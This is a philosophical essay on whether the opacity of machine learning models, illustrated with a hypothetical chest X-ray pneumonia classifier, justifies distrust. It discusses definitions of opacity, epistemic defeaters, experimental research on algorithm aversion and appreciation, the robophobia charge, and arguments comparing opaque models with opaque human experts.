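# When Is Opacity a Reason for Distrust of Machine Learning Models?

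## What opacity is and what it means to distrust a model

A machine learning model is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs by a rule no programmer wrote. Engineers supply examples, and a learning procedure searches for a rule that fits them. The resulting rule is often accurate but nearly always hard to follow, even for the engineers. Philosophers call this epistemic opacity, and it is commonly known as the black box problem. "Epistemic" means related to knowledge and reasons for belief. In a standard example from medicine, Creel (2020) notes in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* that doctors often leave diagnostic software unused because it gives no explanation for its diagnoses, even where it demonstrably reduces error. Whether these doctors are reasonable or merely prejudiced is a question for epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief. The question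 has no quick answer, partly because "opacity" and "distrust" each cover several different things.

### Training and testing

Suppose a hospital wants a program that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. Engineers collect X-rays that radiologists have labelled "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia" and divide them into a training set and a test set. They choose a type of model, most likely a neural network.

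*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) describes a neural network as a mathematical function built from many small units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the outcome on. The weights are the network's main parameters, and a network for reading images may have ten million of them. Engineers decide how many neurons there are and how they connect. That choice fixes a family of possible functions, and the values of the weights determine which of them the network computes.

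Training is the search for a good setting of the weights. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the radiologists' labels. The simplest version scores 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, but training normally uses a smoother measure because the usual method, gradient descent, works only if the loss has a slope to follow. Gradient descent adjusts the weights a little at a time in the direction that lowers the average loss on the training set. Nobody chooses the individual weights, and there is no reason to expect any one of them to stand for something a radiologist would recognise, such as fluid in the left lung. Stein and Raidl distinguish two kinds of ignorance that result. People do not know which real-world patterns the finished function encodes (prediction opacity), and they do not understand how the weights developed as they did (learning opacity). A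 doctor deciding whether to believe an output is mostly concerned with prediction opacity.

A low loss on the training set is weak evidence that a network will do well on new examples, since a network with millions of weights can come close to memorising the ones it was trained on. Engineers therefore test the finished network on examples that were not used in training, called the test set. Suppose the hospital's classifier labels 1,900 of 2,000 test images correctly, a test accuracy of 95%. If the test images are a random sample of the images the hospital will see in future, the standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 2,000), or about half a percentage point, so the true accuracy is very probably between 94% and 96%.

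That "if" matters because *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) describes machine learning practice as full of models that do extremely well in training and fail in use, either because the data have changed or because the model exploited confounding information, some feature that happened to coincide with the right answer. The accuracy figure also counts missed pneumonias and false alarms as equal errors. Still, 95% accuracy on fresh images is evidence in the hypothetical classifier's favor, and anyone who distrusts it has to explain why that evidence is not enough.

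### Humphreys's definition

Most of the philosophical literature starts from a definition in Paul Humphreys's *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009). On this definition, a process is epistemically opaque to a person X at a time t when X does not know, at t, all of its "epistemically relevant elements". The process is *essentially* opaque to X when X could not know all of them, given the kind of being X is. Humphreys thinks most simulations are essentially opaque to humans, because the computations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand in practice.

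Essential opacity rules out knowing all of a model's elements together, but any single element may still be knowable. An engineer can look up any one of the classifier's ten million weights and redo any one of its multiplications with a pencil, but cannot take in enough of them together to see why a particular X-ray was classified as "pneumonia".

Surveyable mathematical proofs offer a helpful contrast to opacity. As Beisbart (2021) recounts in *Opacity thought through*, Thomas Tymoczko called a proof surveyable if mathematicians can definitively check it by hand. He held that Appel and Haken's proof of the four-colour theorem (four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ) was not surveyable, because a computer had to establish a property of more than 1,000 configurations. In 2018, Juan Manuel Durán and Nico Formanek applied the idea to simulations. On their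 version, a process is opaque to people who cannot survey all the steps of the justification it provides. Humphreys also discusses proofs, but to show that relevance varies with the reader: a step that one person needs as part of the justification may seem too trivial to count to another.

Beisbart objects that Humphreys's phrase "epistemically relevant elements" is unclear. If the elements are large, such as the solution of a set of equations for one moment in time, there are few of them and a scientist can know their results, so the simulation is not opaque. If they are small, such as single additions, it is doubtful that each one is relevant. Durán and Formanek avoid this problem by asking only whether anyone can check the whole computation by hand.

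That answer works less well for the classifier. Checking every step of a simulation would at least show that the output follows from equations that scientists chose for a reason, whereas checking the classifier's arithmetic would show only that the computer multiplied correctly, not whether the function has anything to do with pneumonia. The elements that matter are facts about which features of an image the output depends on, and whether those features are signs of disease. Humphreys seems to have moved in this direction himself. According to *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), he later described neural networks as "representationally" opaque, and the quantities such networks compute may have no clear meaning for scientists in the field. Beisbart's proposal, which he makes for simulations, also fits the classifier better. He proposes that a method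 is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise.

### Sources and levels of opacity

*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder 2026) lists three sources of opacity that Jenna Burrell identified in a 2016 paper: corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and scale and complexity. All three could affect the X-ray classifier. The company that sells it may refuse to release the weights or the training images. Even if the company publishes everything, a radiologist who cannot read code still won't understand how the classifier works. And even the company's best engineer, with full access, cannot grasp the joint effect of its ten million weights. A court order or a change of policy can end secrecy, and education or a competent colleague can make up for a lack of skill. Scale has no such simple remedy, and it is the source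 closest to what Humphreys meant by opacity.

Creel sets aside secrecy and lack of skill to focus on the opacity that troubles skilled and knowledgeable people. She asks what exactly these people want to know, and distinguishes three levels.

*Functional transparency* is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rule by which a system turns inputs into outputs. A machine learning system involves two algorithms. Engineers know the learning algorithm because they selected it, but they cannot state the algorithm it produced, which is the procedure the classifier actually uses to detect pneumonia.

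*Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. The classifier is fairly transparent in one sense. Creel points out that, at least for smaller networks, someone who has the weights and the input can trace every neuron's response through the layers to the output. But the trace does not show why the network classified the image correctly or how much each neuron contributed.

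*Run transparency* is knowledge of what happened in a particular run, with particular hardware and data. Creel's example is a telescope carried by a balloon, where cosmic rays can flip bits and corrupt the data. Studying the algorithm or the code would not reveal such an error. At the hospital, a comparable fault might be a scanner sending images with inverted contrast to the classifier after an update.

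Creel argues that these levels are independent. A hospital could have all of a model's code and a complete log of every run while nobody could describe the rule the model learned. Saying only that a model is opaque is therefore not very informative, because different gaps in knowledge hide different mistakes.

Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, treats opacity as a relation between a person and a system, so the same system can be opaque to one person and not to another. He calls opacity shallow when the people affected do not know how a system reached its output but the institution that runs it could find out, standard when the experts do not know either, and deep when even the experts' best efforts could not remove it. A patient at the hospital may face shallow opacity about how the images were collected and standard opacity about the learned rule. Opacity can also change over time.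 A model may become less opaque to a radiologist after a conversation with its developers, and a new research technique could reveal what no engineer can see today. A system can become more opaque to the remaining staff when an engineer resigns.

Beisbart suggests that when philosophers call a model opaque without saying to whom, they can be taken to mean opaque to a human of average abilities. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, instead considers opacity to the decision-maker or responsible agent. Schliesser's choice seems better for questions about distrust, since it is the radiologist, for example, who must decide whether to believe a classifier's output. Her own inability to understand the classifier need not matter much if she can ask someone who does, but no such person exists when the classifier is opaque because of its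 scale.

### Distrust

In ordinary life, distrust has a moral side. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, present trust as reliance plus an "extra factor", such as an expectation of goodwill or responsibility. This is why we can be betrayed by a friend who reveals a secret but not by a light bulb that fails. Following the philosopher Katherine Hawley, they add that distrust is more than a lack of trust, because it carries a moral criticism. For example, they neither trust nor distrust a physician to repair a car. According to Hawley's chapter *Trust and Distrust*, both attitudes involve taking people to have committed themselves to something. An X-ray classifier does not seem able to commit itself to anything, so on Hawley's account distrust in the full sense probably does not apply to it.

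A doctor can still distrust the classifier in a thinner, purely epistemic sense. She does so if doubts about it as a source lead her to believe its outputs less firmly than its test accuracy alone would warrant, or to decline to rely on them without a further check. Going by test accuracy alone, she should expect about 19 in 20 of all its outputs to be right, though the share among its "pneumonia" outputs depends on how common pneumonia is. She distrusts the classifier if she expects only 16 in 20 of all its outputs to be right because she suspects that it responds to something other than lungs.

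A doctor may ignore the classifier because she has never heard of it or because her clinic has not paid for it. She lacks trust in the model but does not distrust it, because she has no doubts about it.

Distrust also differs from disbelief. Disbelieving an output means thinking it false, but a doctor who expects 16 outputs in 20 to be right still thinks each one is probably true. Even if she distrusted the classifier completely, she would only return to the opinion she held before seeing the output. Someone who regularly concluded the opposite of what the classifier indicated would be treating it as informative, like a compass that always points south.

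A moral complaint about a model is easy to confuse with distrust of it. Müller observes that an applicant who asks why a bank's system rejected their credit card application wants reasons that justify the decision as well as a causal explanation. A patient may want the same for a diagnosis that nobody can explain, and may be right to want it, even if the diagnosis is correct and everyone involved knows it to be reliable. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* suggests that epistemic justification might be a prerequisite for moral justification, since an unreliable model will almost inevitably fail to meet demands of fairness or legitimacy. But a model can be reliable even when the people who run it never give those subject to its decisions the explanation they are owed.

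### Reasons and defeaters

An epistemic reason bears on whether a claim is true, while a practical reason bears on whether it would be good to do something, such as buy the classifier or act on its output. The hospital might decline to use the model because its insurer objects, or because junior radiologists would lose the chance to practise. Both may be excellent reasons, but neither makes any of the model's outputs less likely to be correct. Refusing to rely on a model therefore shows distrust in the epistemic sense only if the reason for refusing is epistemic.

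A "defeater" is information that takes away a person's justification for a belief. Since John Pollock, epistemologists have usually recognised two kinds. Suppose the doctor believes that a patient has pneumonia because the classifier's output was "pneumonia". A more sensitive scan that shows clear lungs is a *rebutting* defeater because it is evidence that the belief is false. News that the scanner was sending corrupted images all morning is an *undercutting* defeater. It takes away her reason to treat the output as evidence about the patient's lungs, without giving her any reason to think the patient is healthy. Defeat can also be partial, for example if only some of the morning's images were corrupted.

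Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, lists circumstances in which a user should withhold or revisit deference to an AI system that otherwise deserves it: the question lies outside the system's validated domain; there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors; a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees; or the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not take into account. The first two are undercutting defeaters. The last two are more often rebutting defeaters, though either could be both.

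Opacity is not on Lange's list. In his argument, it hides the things that would defeat a belief but does not itself defeat one. Human experts hesitate, contradict themselves and give reasons that others can criticise. In Lange's view, AI systems lack these clear markers of failure, and their users may find it very hard to notice that something has gone wrong.

### Evidence of error or obstacle to finding it

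Opacity might therefore support distrust in two ways. It might be evidence that a model errs, so that if two models have the same test score, the opaque one is more likely to have something wrong with it. Or it might be unrelated to how often models err, and only prevent people from finding errors or ruling them out.

Opacity can be evidence of error when both have a common cause. Creel discusses climate models that programmers have patched over many years with "kludges", local fixes that make the program run but have no basis in theory. She agrees with the philosophers Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg that kludging produces both opacity and artifacts, meaning unwanted results that come from the program itself. If a climate model is opaque because of kludging, its opacity is therefore some reason to suspect artifacts. The same is less obviously true of neural networks, since their size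 and the way training works make good and bad ones alike opaque. Doboszewski and Elder argue that opacity, including opacity from machine learning, need not make an inference less reliable when other methods provide independent checks. Computational reliabilists go further and hold that a reliable process justifies belief in its outputs whether or not anyone can see how it works.

The case for opacity as an obstacle is easier to make. Suppose a transparent model and an opaque model both score 95% on a test, and each has a 10% chance of a hidden defect that will make it do much worse in use. Experts would find such a defect 90% of the time in the transparent model, because they can see inside it, but only 20% of the time in the opaque one. If they inspect both models and find nothing, the chance of a defect falls to about 1% for the transparent model but only to about 8% for the opaque one.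 Opacity kept the inspection from removing most of the initial doubt about the second model.

The size of the initial doubt therefore matters a great deal. If the chance of a hidden defect had started at one in a thousand, it would end below that for both models, and a preference for the transparent one would have little to do with evidence. How often models that test well have serious hidden defects is an empirical question, which we can't answer just by knowing that a model is opaque.

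The two possibilities also call for different remedies. If opacity makes a model more likely to be faulty, it counts against the model, and stronger evidence of other kinds has to outweigh it. If opacity only makes faults harder to find, another way of finding them would work as well as seeing inside the model. Creel reports such a case from cosmology, where scientists found coding errors by running the same model on two standard software packages, CLASS and CAMB, and comparing the results.

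## The charge that distrust of algorithms is a bias

Many psychologists and legal scholars think doctors leave accurate diagnostic software unused because people are prejudiced against machines. The suspicion goes back to 1954, when the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies comparing human forecasters with statistical formulas and found that the formulas did better. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey report in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) that formulas outperformed humans by an average of 10% in a later meta-analysis of 136 studies, yet experts and laypeople often stuck with human judgment. If prejudice explains this, a doctor who cites opacity as her reason for distrusting the software may only be rationalizing her prejudice.

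### Betting against the better forecaster

Dietvorst and colleagues ran five studies to find out when people reject an algorithm. They use "algorithm" for any forecasting formula or rule, and theirs was an ordinary statistical model. In three of the studies, participants played a business school admissions officer. They read eight facts about a real past applicant, such as test scores and interview quality, and forecast how well the applicant later did, as a percentile among classmates. In the other two, run online, participants ranked US states by their number of departing airline passengers, using facts such as population and the number of major airports.

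In four of the studies, the researchers varied what participants saw before placing a bet. Some saw the model's forecasts, some saw a human's (usually their own), some saw both and some saw neither. Those who saw forecasts went through 15 applicants or 10 states and learned the right answer after each one. Everyone then chose whether the model or the human would determine their bonus. In the first study, participants made one choice for ten new applicants and earned $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth. Online participants bet on a single state for up to $1.

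The model was better in every study. Human forecasts had 15–29% more error than the model's for the students and 90–97% more for the airline passengers. But people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it. In the first study, roughly 64% of those who had not seen them chose the model, against about 23% of those who had seen both human and model forecasts (shares consistent with the paper's test statistics). Of the 741 people across all five studies who saw both, 610 saw the model do better. Even these 610 bet on it less often than people who had never seen it perform, although in one of the four studies that allow the comparison, the difference could have been due to chance.

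Vanity does not fully explain the effect, which also appeared when the human forecaster was a stranger. But the size of the effect varied a great deal. In the larger online study, among participants who thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast, 63% of those who had not seen it perform bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had.

Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. In the first study, average confidence in the model fell from a little over 3 on a five-point scale to about 2.6 among people who saw its forecasts, while their confidence in their own forecasts hardly changed. Part of the fall was a correction. Online participants who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, when it managed only 6. Those who had seen the model's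 forecasts expected about 15. They were right to think less of the model, but betting on themselves is hard to defend, since on average they expected to get only about nine states exactly right.

### People who prefer the algorithm

Other experiments point the opposite way. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked people to make an estimate, gave them advice, let them revise their answer and measured how far each person moved towards the advice. If someone guesses that a man in a photograph weighs 143 pounds, is told "163 pounds" and changes the guess to 153, they have moved halfway, so the advice gets a weight of 0.5.

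All participants received the same numerical advice, but some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. In the photograph task, participants gave the advice an average weight of 0.45 when they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from people. The pattern held for forecasts of song rankings and even of romantic attraction. When Logg and colleagues reused the airline task, 88% of participants preferred to stake their bonus on the algorithm rather than on another participant, and 66% preferred the algorithm to themselves. In contrast, a group of 70 US national security professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, which made their forecasts less accurate.

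Logg and colleagues' findings are consistent with the earlier studies by Dietvorst and colleagues. Logg's participants received no feedback on performance, and people in the earlier studies who had not seen the model err were also fairly willing to use it.

Another experiment shows why "aversion" and "appreciation" are poor opposites. Logg and colleagues told some participants that the advice they received came from one randomly chosen person, and others that it came from an algorithm drawing on the estimates of 314 people. A stranger's advice should get a weight of about 0.5, since the stranger is about as likely to be right as the participant, and an average of 314 estimates should get a weight close to 1. Participants gave the stranger about 0.25 and the algorithm only 0.34. They preferred the algorithm but underused it by more than they underused the person.

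### Where the evidence stands

*Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of economic experiments, rejects both generalisations. It finds that people rely on AI selectively, sometimes too much and sometimes too little. In one study, participants followed bad advice more readily when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human, and earned less as a result. In another, participants underused both human and AI agents, even when the agents demonstrably outperformed them. The second result suggests that some apparent aversion to algorithms is a reluctance to hand over decisions to anyone.

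*In Praise of Computation* (2025) reports preliminary findings from simple choices between a human and an algorithm in a range of settings. People were about equally divided. Many moved towards the algorithm when they learned something about it, and many others did not change their minds.

Irlenbusch cites a 2021 forecasting experiment in which experience and feedback made people less averse to an algorithm, because they learned how its performance compared with their own. *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* reports that the aversion disappears as the AI error that people learn about gets smaller. People seem to be responding, at least in part, to the size of the error.

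Measured distrust also depends on how researchers ask about it. When an earlier study asked people to rate their trust in humans and algorithms, without any information about performance, humans received higher ratings in 77% of tasks. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026) adapted that study and the betting experiment of Dietvorst and colleagues for eight language models from 2024. The models' ratings favored human experts, but their bets favored algorithms, even ones with a worse record. Language models are not people, but the result is a reason to be cautious about inferring what someone will rely on from what they say about trust.

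### Woods on robophobia

*Robophobia*, by the legal scholar Andrew Keane Woods, makes the broadest version of the charge. Woods defines robophobia as a bias against robots, algorithms and other nonhuman deciders, and finds it in hospitals, courts, armies and traffic policy. He argues that people demand near-perfect performance from machines, insist on explanations they do not require of humans, punish machines more harshly for the same conduct, and want a human in the loop even where that makes results worse. In his view, this bias causes deaths and wastes money because people keep relying on humans for decisions that machines would make better.

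Woods's remedy is to ask, "What is the alternative?" A vaccine carries some risk, but a sensible parent compares it with the risk of going unvaccinated. In the same way, a hospital should compare a diagnostic model's errors with those of the doctors who would otherwise make the diagnosis. Woods would even accept a machine that is worse than people if there were good reason to expect it to surpass them soon.

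Woods deals with opacity only briefly, replying that researchers are getting better at interpreting machine decisions and that human decisions are often inscrutable too. The comparison with humans needs a longer examination than Woods gives it. But Woods also concedes that it can make sense to hold machines to a higher standard when information about their performance is lacking, and this concession matters more for the X-ray classifier. Someone who distrusts an opaque model may be claiming that such information is lacking, if she thinks that a test score leaves out something she needs to know.

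Some of Woods's evidence is weaker than the argument requires. Woods writes that the participants of Dietvorst and colleagues "immediately and almost completely" lost faith in the algorithm, but their faith fell by only about half a point on a five-point scale. Woods also cites Tesla's figure of one accident per 3.34 million miles with its semi-autonomous features switched on, against one per 492,000 miles for US driving in general, and concludes that these cars crash seven times less often. But drivers use such features largely on motorways, where everyone crashes less often per mile, while the national figure includes city streets and old cars. A person can therefore doubt the comparison without being afraid of robots.

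### Causes that are errors and causes that are not

Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, are more careful about when aversion is a mistake. Preferring the human looks like a serious mistake if the algorithm is known to do better, may or may not be a mistake if nobody knows which is better, and is not a mistake if people do better. Sunstein and Gaffe also distinguish five main causes of aversion, only some of which involve bad reasoning.

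A *desire for agency* is the wish to decide for oneself, as when a driver would rather find the way than follow a GPS. This preference implies nothing about whether the GPS is accurate. It can be easy to satisfy. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a follow-up to their 2015 paper, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. *Moral or emotional qualms*, for example about a machine deciding who gets bail, are not errors of reasoning either, unless the person mistakes them for evidence of inaccuracy.

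The *belief that human experts have unique knowledge* is a factual claim, and it may be true. A radiologist who knows her patient has just had lung surgery has information the classifier never received, and she is right to use it. She is mistaken only if she assumes she has such an advantage in every case, or keeps believing she has it after her own record shows otherwise.

*Ignorance about why algorithms perform well* is the cause of distrust closest to opacity. Such ignorance is not a fault in itself. Someone who has seen no track record and cannot see how a model works has little reason to rely on it. She makes an error if she later sees a good track record and gives it no weight merely because she cannot explain it.

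The remaining cause is *asymmetrical forgiveness*, which means reacting more negatively to an algorithm's error than to a person's. Dietvorst and colleagues identified this cause, and it looks the most like a plain bias.

### What would show a bias

A fair test of bias compares how much someone relies on a machine and on a person when she has equally good evidence that each is accurate and an error by either would do the same harm. She is biased against the machine if she relies on it less, and in its favor if she relies on it more. The strength of the evidence depends on more than the accuracy score. A score of 95% on 20 X-rays is weaker evidence than the same score on 2,000, and a score on adults is weak evidence about children.

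The betting experiments meet these conditions fairly well. Most participants who saw both forecasters had better evidence for the model than for the human, and a wrong forecast cost them the same whether the model or the human made it. They still relied on the model less. Attachment to their own judgment may explain some participants' choices, but it cannot explain the choices in the study where they bet on a stranger.

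The preference for algorithmic advice in the advice experiments does not prove a bias towards machines. Only the label on the advice changed, but the label is itself evidence. People may reasonably think that an algorithm is better than an unknown group of strangers at guessing weights, and they may give its advice more credit when they have no other information.

### Why a machine's error can mean more

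The same error can be different evidence about an algorithm than about a person, so unequal reactions to it, the best-known sign of bias, are not always biased. Once trained, the hypothetical X-ray classifier is deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same output for the same image. If it misses a pneumonia, it will miss it again on every identical image, and probably on many similar ones. A radiologist who misses it at the end of a long shift might well catch it the next morning.

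Suppose the classifier and the radiologist each misdiagnose 5% of patients. The radiologist's errors are lapses that are equally likely with any patient. The classifier misdiagnoses all the patients with pacemakers, who make up 5% of the total, and no others. A doctor sees both the radiologist and the classifier misdiagnose a patient with a pacemaker. The radiologist still has a 5% chance of misdiagnosing the next such patient, while the classifier is certain to do so. The doctor should therefore forgive the radiologist but stop using the classifier for patients with pacemakers.

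She should keep using the classifier for everyone else. On a patient chosen at random, it is still as likely to be wrong as the radiologist, but on patients without pacemakers it is never wrong. If she sends only the pacemaker patients to the radiologist, the overall error rate falls from 5% to 0.25%. A harsher reaction to the machine's error is justified only for cases of the same kind.

Opacity makes it hard to tell which cases those are. In the example, the doctor knows that the pacemaker caused the miss. In practice, she sees a single missed pneumonia in an elderly man with a pacemaker, whose image came from a portable scanner, and any of these features might have caused the miss. Until someone finds out which, she has some reason to doubt the classifier's outputs for all elderly patients and all portable scans. With a more transparent model, she might limit her doubt to the right group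 straight away.

This defence fits some of the reactions that critics call irrational. Dietvorst and colleagues describe a driver who forgives herself for choosing a slow route but becomes reluctant to use her GPS "in a similar situation" after it makes the same mistake. Her reluctance is sensible if the GPS treats similar traffic in the same way every time. Woods complains that Arizona's governor shut down Uber's self-driving programme after one of its cars killed a pedestrian, yet announced no new policy in response to the thousand or so people killed in crashes with human drivers that year. There was good reason to halt the cars and look for the fault, because a fault in one car's software is likely to be in every car that runs it, whereas one motorist's lapse is little evidence about others. But the crash could not show that the cars were more dangerous than human drivers overall.

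The defence does not apply to the experiments of Dietvorst and colleagues. Their paid forecasts concerned applicants or states drawn at random from the same pool as those in the practice round, and no case came up twice. Participants had to accept or reject the model for the whole set of paid forecasts, so they could not reject it only where it was weak. Only average accuracy mattered, and the practice round had usually shown that the model's was better. Participants also rated humans as better than the model at learning from mistakes, but nobody received feedback during the paid forecasts, so this ability could not help. Woods cites a survey in which judges assigned more responsibility to autonomous vehicles than to human-operated cars for the same conduct, but deciding who is responsible for a crash is a separate matter from predicting future crashes.

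### Source and opacity

The central experiments on both sides varied whether a forecast came from a machine or a person and whether participants had seen its results, but not how much participants could see of the machine's workings. Dietvorst and colleagues told everyone that "thoughtful analysts" had built the model from the same kinds of data participants would receive, and they list transparency among the features they did not explore. Logg and colleagues kept their algorithm a black box, and people still preferred its advice. Opacity alone evidently does not make people reject an algorithm's advice, at least when they have seen no errors and the stakes are low.

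A few studies have varied transparency, and they offer little evidence that explanations cure aversion to algorithms. Irlenbusch reports that, in a 2026 study by Dargnies, Hakimov and Kübler, telling people how a hiring algorithm weighted applicants' characteristics did not make them more willing to accept it. In a 2020 study by Schmidt and colleagues, participants classified film reviews with a model's help. Highlighting keywords or displaying the model's confidence could reduce their trust when the model's logic looked unintuitive. That loss of trust might be a mistake, since an unintuitive rule can still be accurate. But if the highlighted words had no proper connection to the right answer, it might be what transparency is meant to produce. Sunstein and Gaffe list the net effect of interpretability as an open question.

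These studies examine what influences people's trust in algorithms, not whether their trust or distrust is justified. To show that the doctor is biased against *opacity*, an experiment would have to offer her a transparent model and an opaque one, with equal stakes and equally good evidence of accuracy. Even then, trusting the opaque model less would be a bias only if seeing inside the transparent one had given her no further evidence about its accuracy.

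### Never finding out

People can also keep overruling an accurate model without being biased against machines. De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023), in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, analyse a mathematical model of a decision-maker who supervises a machine through a long series of high-stakes choices. In their example, a doctor deciding whether to perform a biopsy revises her opinion of the machine whenever she learns whether it was right, but she learns this only if she performs the biopsy. When she overrules the machine's recommendation to perform one, she gets no result and her opinion doesn't change. De Véricourt and Gurkan call this verification bias, a bias in the evidence she receives, whatever her attitude to machines.

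*Is Your Machine Better Than You?* proves that in some conditions the doctor hesitates forever. She never ignores the machine completely, but she keeps overruling it and never finds out whether it is better than she is. There is also some probability that the missing feedback leads her to believe wrongly that the machine is better. The paper is theoretical, so it does not show how many real doctors are in this position.

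A radiologist who dismisses the classifier's "pneumonia" outputs and sends the patients home could easily be one of them. Her initial doubt may have been reasonable, but it now keeps her from collecting the evidence that could remove it. This is a bigger problem if the classifier is opaque, because she cannot study how it works instead. The hospital could collect the missing evidence by following up a random sample of the patients whose results she overruled and recording how often the classifier had been right.

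## Whether human experts are just as opaque

Woods's reply that human decisions are often inscrutable too has grown into a debate of its own. At its centre is an argument from parity between people and machines:

1. The reasoning of human experts is opaque to other people, and often to the experts themselves.
2. People are often justified in relying on human experts all the same.
3. If opacity alone were enough to justify distrust, nobody would be justified in relying on an opaque expert.
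4. Therefore, opacity alone is not enough to justify distrust of a machine learning model.

The conclusion does not imply that anyone should trust a particular model, because the model may lack whatever justifies relying on a radiologist, such as her training or her record. The conclusion also allows that opacity might justify distrust when combined with some further fact about models, and most critics of the argument are looking for such a fact.

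### Judges, drugs and specialists

*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018) objects to regulators who demand more of machines than of people. That year, a UK House of Lords committee found it unacceptable to deploy any AI system with a substantial impact on someone's life unless it could generate a full explanation of its decisions. No judge could pass this test, because a judge can name the factors behind a sentence and say roughly how much each one counted, but not how her brain settled on those weights. Appeal courts rarely look further, and they are especially reluctant to overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was credible. Zerilli and colleagues think it should be enough for an algorithm to give a similar account, such as a list of the factors that counted for and against an applicant.

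Their argument concerns practical reason, or how actions are justified, which they distinguish from how beliefs are justified. It is mainly about what explanation a defendant or a patient can fairly ask for. An explanation could satisfy that request without telling a doctor how often the algorithm is wrong. But the comparison with people also applies to belief. If a doctor accepts the opinion of a colleague who cannot describe how she reads an X-ray, the same inability cannot be enough reason for him to doubt a classifier.

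The philosopher Alex John London compares opaque models with drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium to stabilise mood though researchers cannot explain how it works. They rely on trials in which patients who took the drug did better than those who did not. London concludes that medicine should not reject accurate models merely because nobody can explain them.

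One reply is that a doctor who prescribes lithium knows what her decision is based on. She knows her patient's symptoms and can check whether the trials included people of the same age and sex. If she passes on a classifier's diagnosis, she may not know which features of the patient led to it. This is a real difference, but a limited one, because she doesn't know which features of a patient make lithium work either, and if the developers publish the details, she can compare her patient with the people in the classifier's test set. But London's comparison holds only if the model's tests are about as good as a drug trial, which is not true of every model.

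Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, thinks we should compare opaque models with human specialists. We expect ordinary people to explain their decisions in terms that most others can follow, but we do not expect this of a structural engineer, whose full reasons would make sense only to someone with similar training. Ross draws on John Hardwig, who argued in 1985 that a layperson can rationally believe an expert's claim without having done the research, being able to do it, or even understanding the evidence. Patients trust doctors because institutions such as licensing boards verify doctors' expertise. Ross suggests that if institutions could verify opaque models too, there would be less need for transparency, because people value it largely as a sign of trustworthiness.

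In ethically significant work, Ross would allow an opaque model, however accurate, only if neither people nor transparent models have done the task on the same scale, no transparent model could do it in practice, and nobody can explain the opaque model in the time available. The X-ray classifier might well fail these conditions, since radiologists already read X-rays. But these are conditions for using a model ethically, and a model that fails them could still be accurate.

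A specialist's reasoning is opaque to her patients but much less so to other specialists, who train her, criticise her methods and sit on the boards that license her. Hardwig's layperson has good reasons to believe that the expert has good reasons. Nobody can review the classifier's reasoning in this way. A licensing body could establish that it is reliable by testing its outputs, but the tests alone would have to provide the assurance that peers and examiners together provide for a human specialist.

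### How well people know their own reasons

The premise that human reasoning is opaque has experimental support. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed evidence that people often cannot tell what influenced their judgments. In one of their studies, shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row and strongly preferred the pair on the far right, but none of them mentioned position when asked for their reasons.

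*Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (Peters, 2022) discusses experiments on "choice blindness" in which Petter Johansson and colleagues showed people two photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. By sleight of hand, the researchers then handed each person the photograph they had rejected and asked them to justify their choice. Most people did not notice the switch and sincerely explained why they had chosen a face they had turned down. The experiments show that people can be wrong about their reasons, but they tested quick preferences rather than judgments like diagnoses, and they do not show that experts are usually wrong about theirs. Still, Zerilli and colleagues point out that hunches and first impressions also play a large part in more serious judgments, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan.

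People also overrate their understanding of how others decide. In *The Human Black-Box*, Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022) asked online participants how well they understood the way a radiologist or an algorithm examines MRI scans to diagnose a disease. On a seven-point scale, participants rated their understanding at an average of 4.69 for the radiologist and 3.17 for the algorithm. Other participants had to explain the process in detail first, and their average ratings were 2.94 for the radiologist and 2.61 for the algorithm. Having to explain the process removed most of the difference. The pattern was similar when participants were asked about judges and recruiters.

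Bonezzi and colleagues think that people imagine how they would make the decision themselves and assume that another human does the same. In another experiment, participants rated their understanding before and after trying to explain the process. Their ratings for the radiologist fell by 1.06 points, but by only 0.36 among those who had first described how they differed from a radiologist, because they had claimed less understanding to begin with.

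A patient who prefers the radiologist because "at least I know how she thinks" is therefore probably mistaken. But the participants were not radiologists, so the study does not show that radiologists fail to understand how other radiologists think. It also does not discredit distrust that is based on something other than a feeling of understanding.

### What giving a reason does

Peters accepts that people's explanations often misdescribe what caused their decisions, but denies that this makes people as opaque as machines. When a recruiter says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience, she also commits herself to treating experience as important from then on. If she ignores it the next day, colleagues will call her inconsistent. The reason she gave may therefore guide her later decisions even if it didn't cause the first one. Philosophers call this effect "mindshaping".

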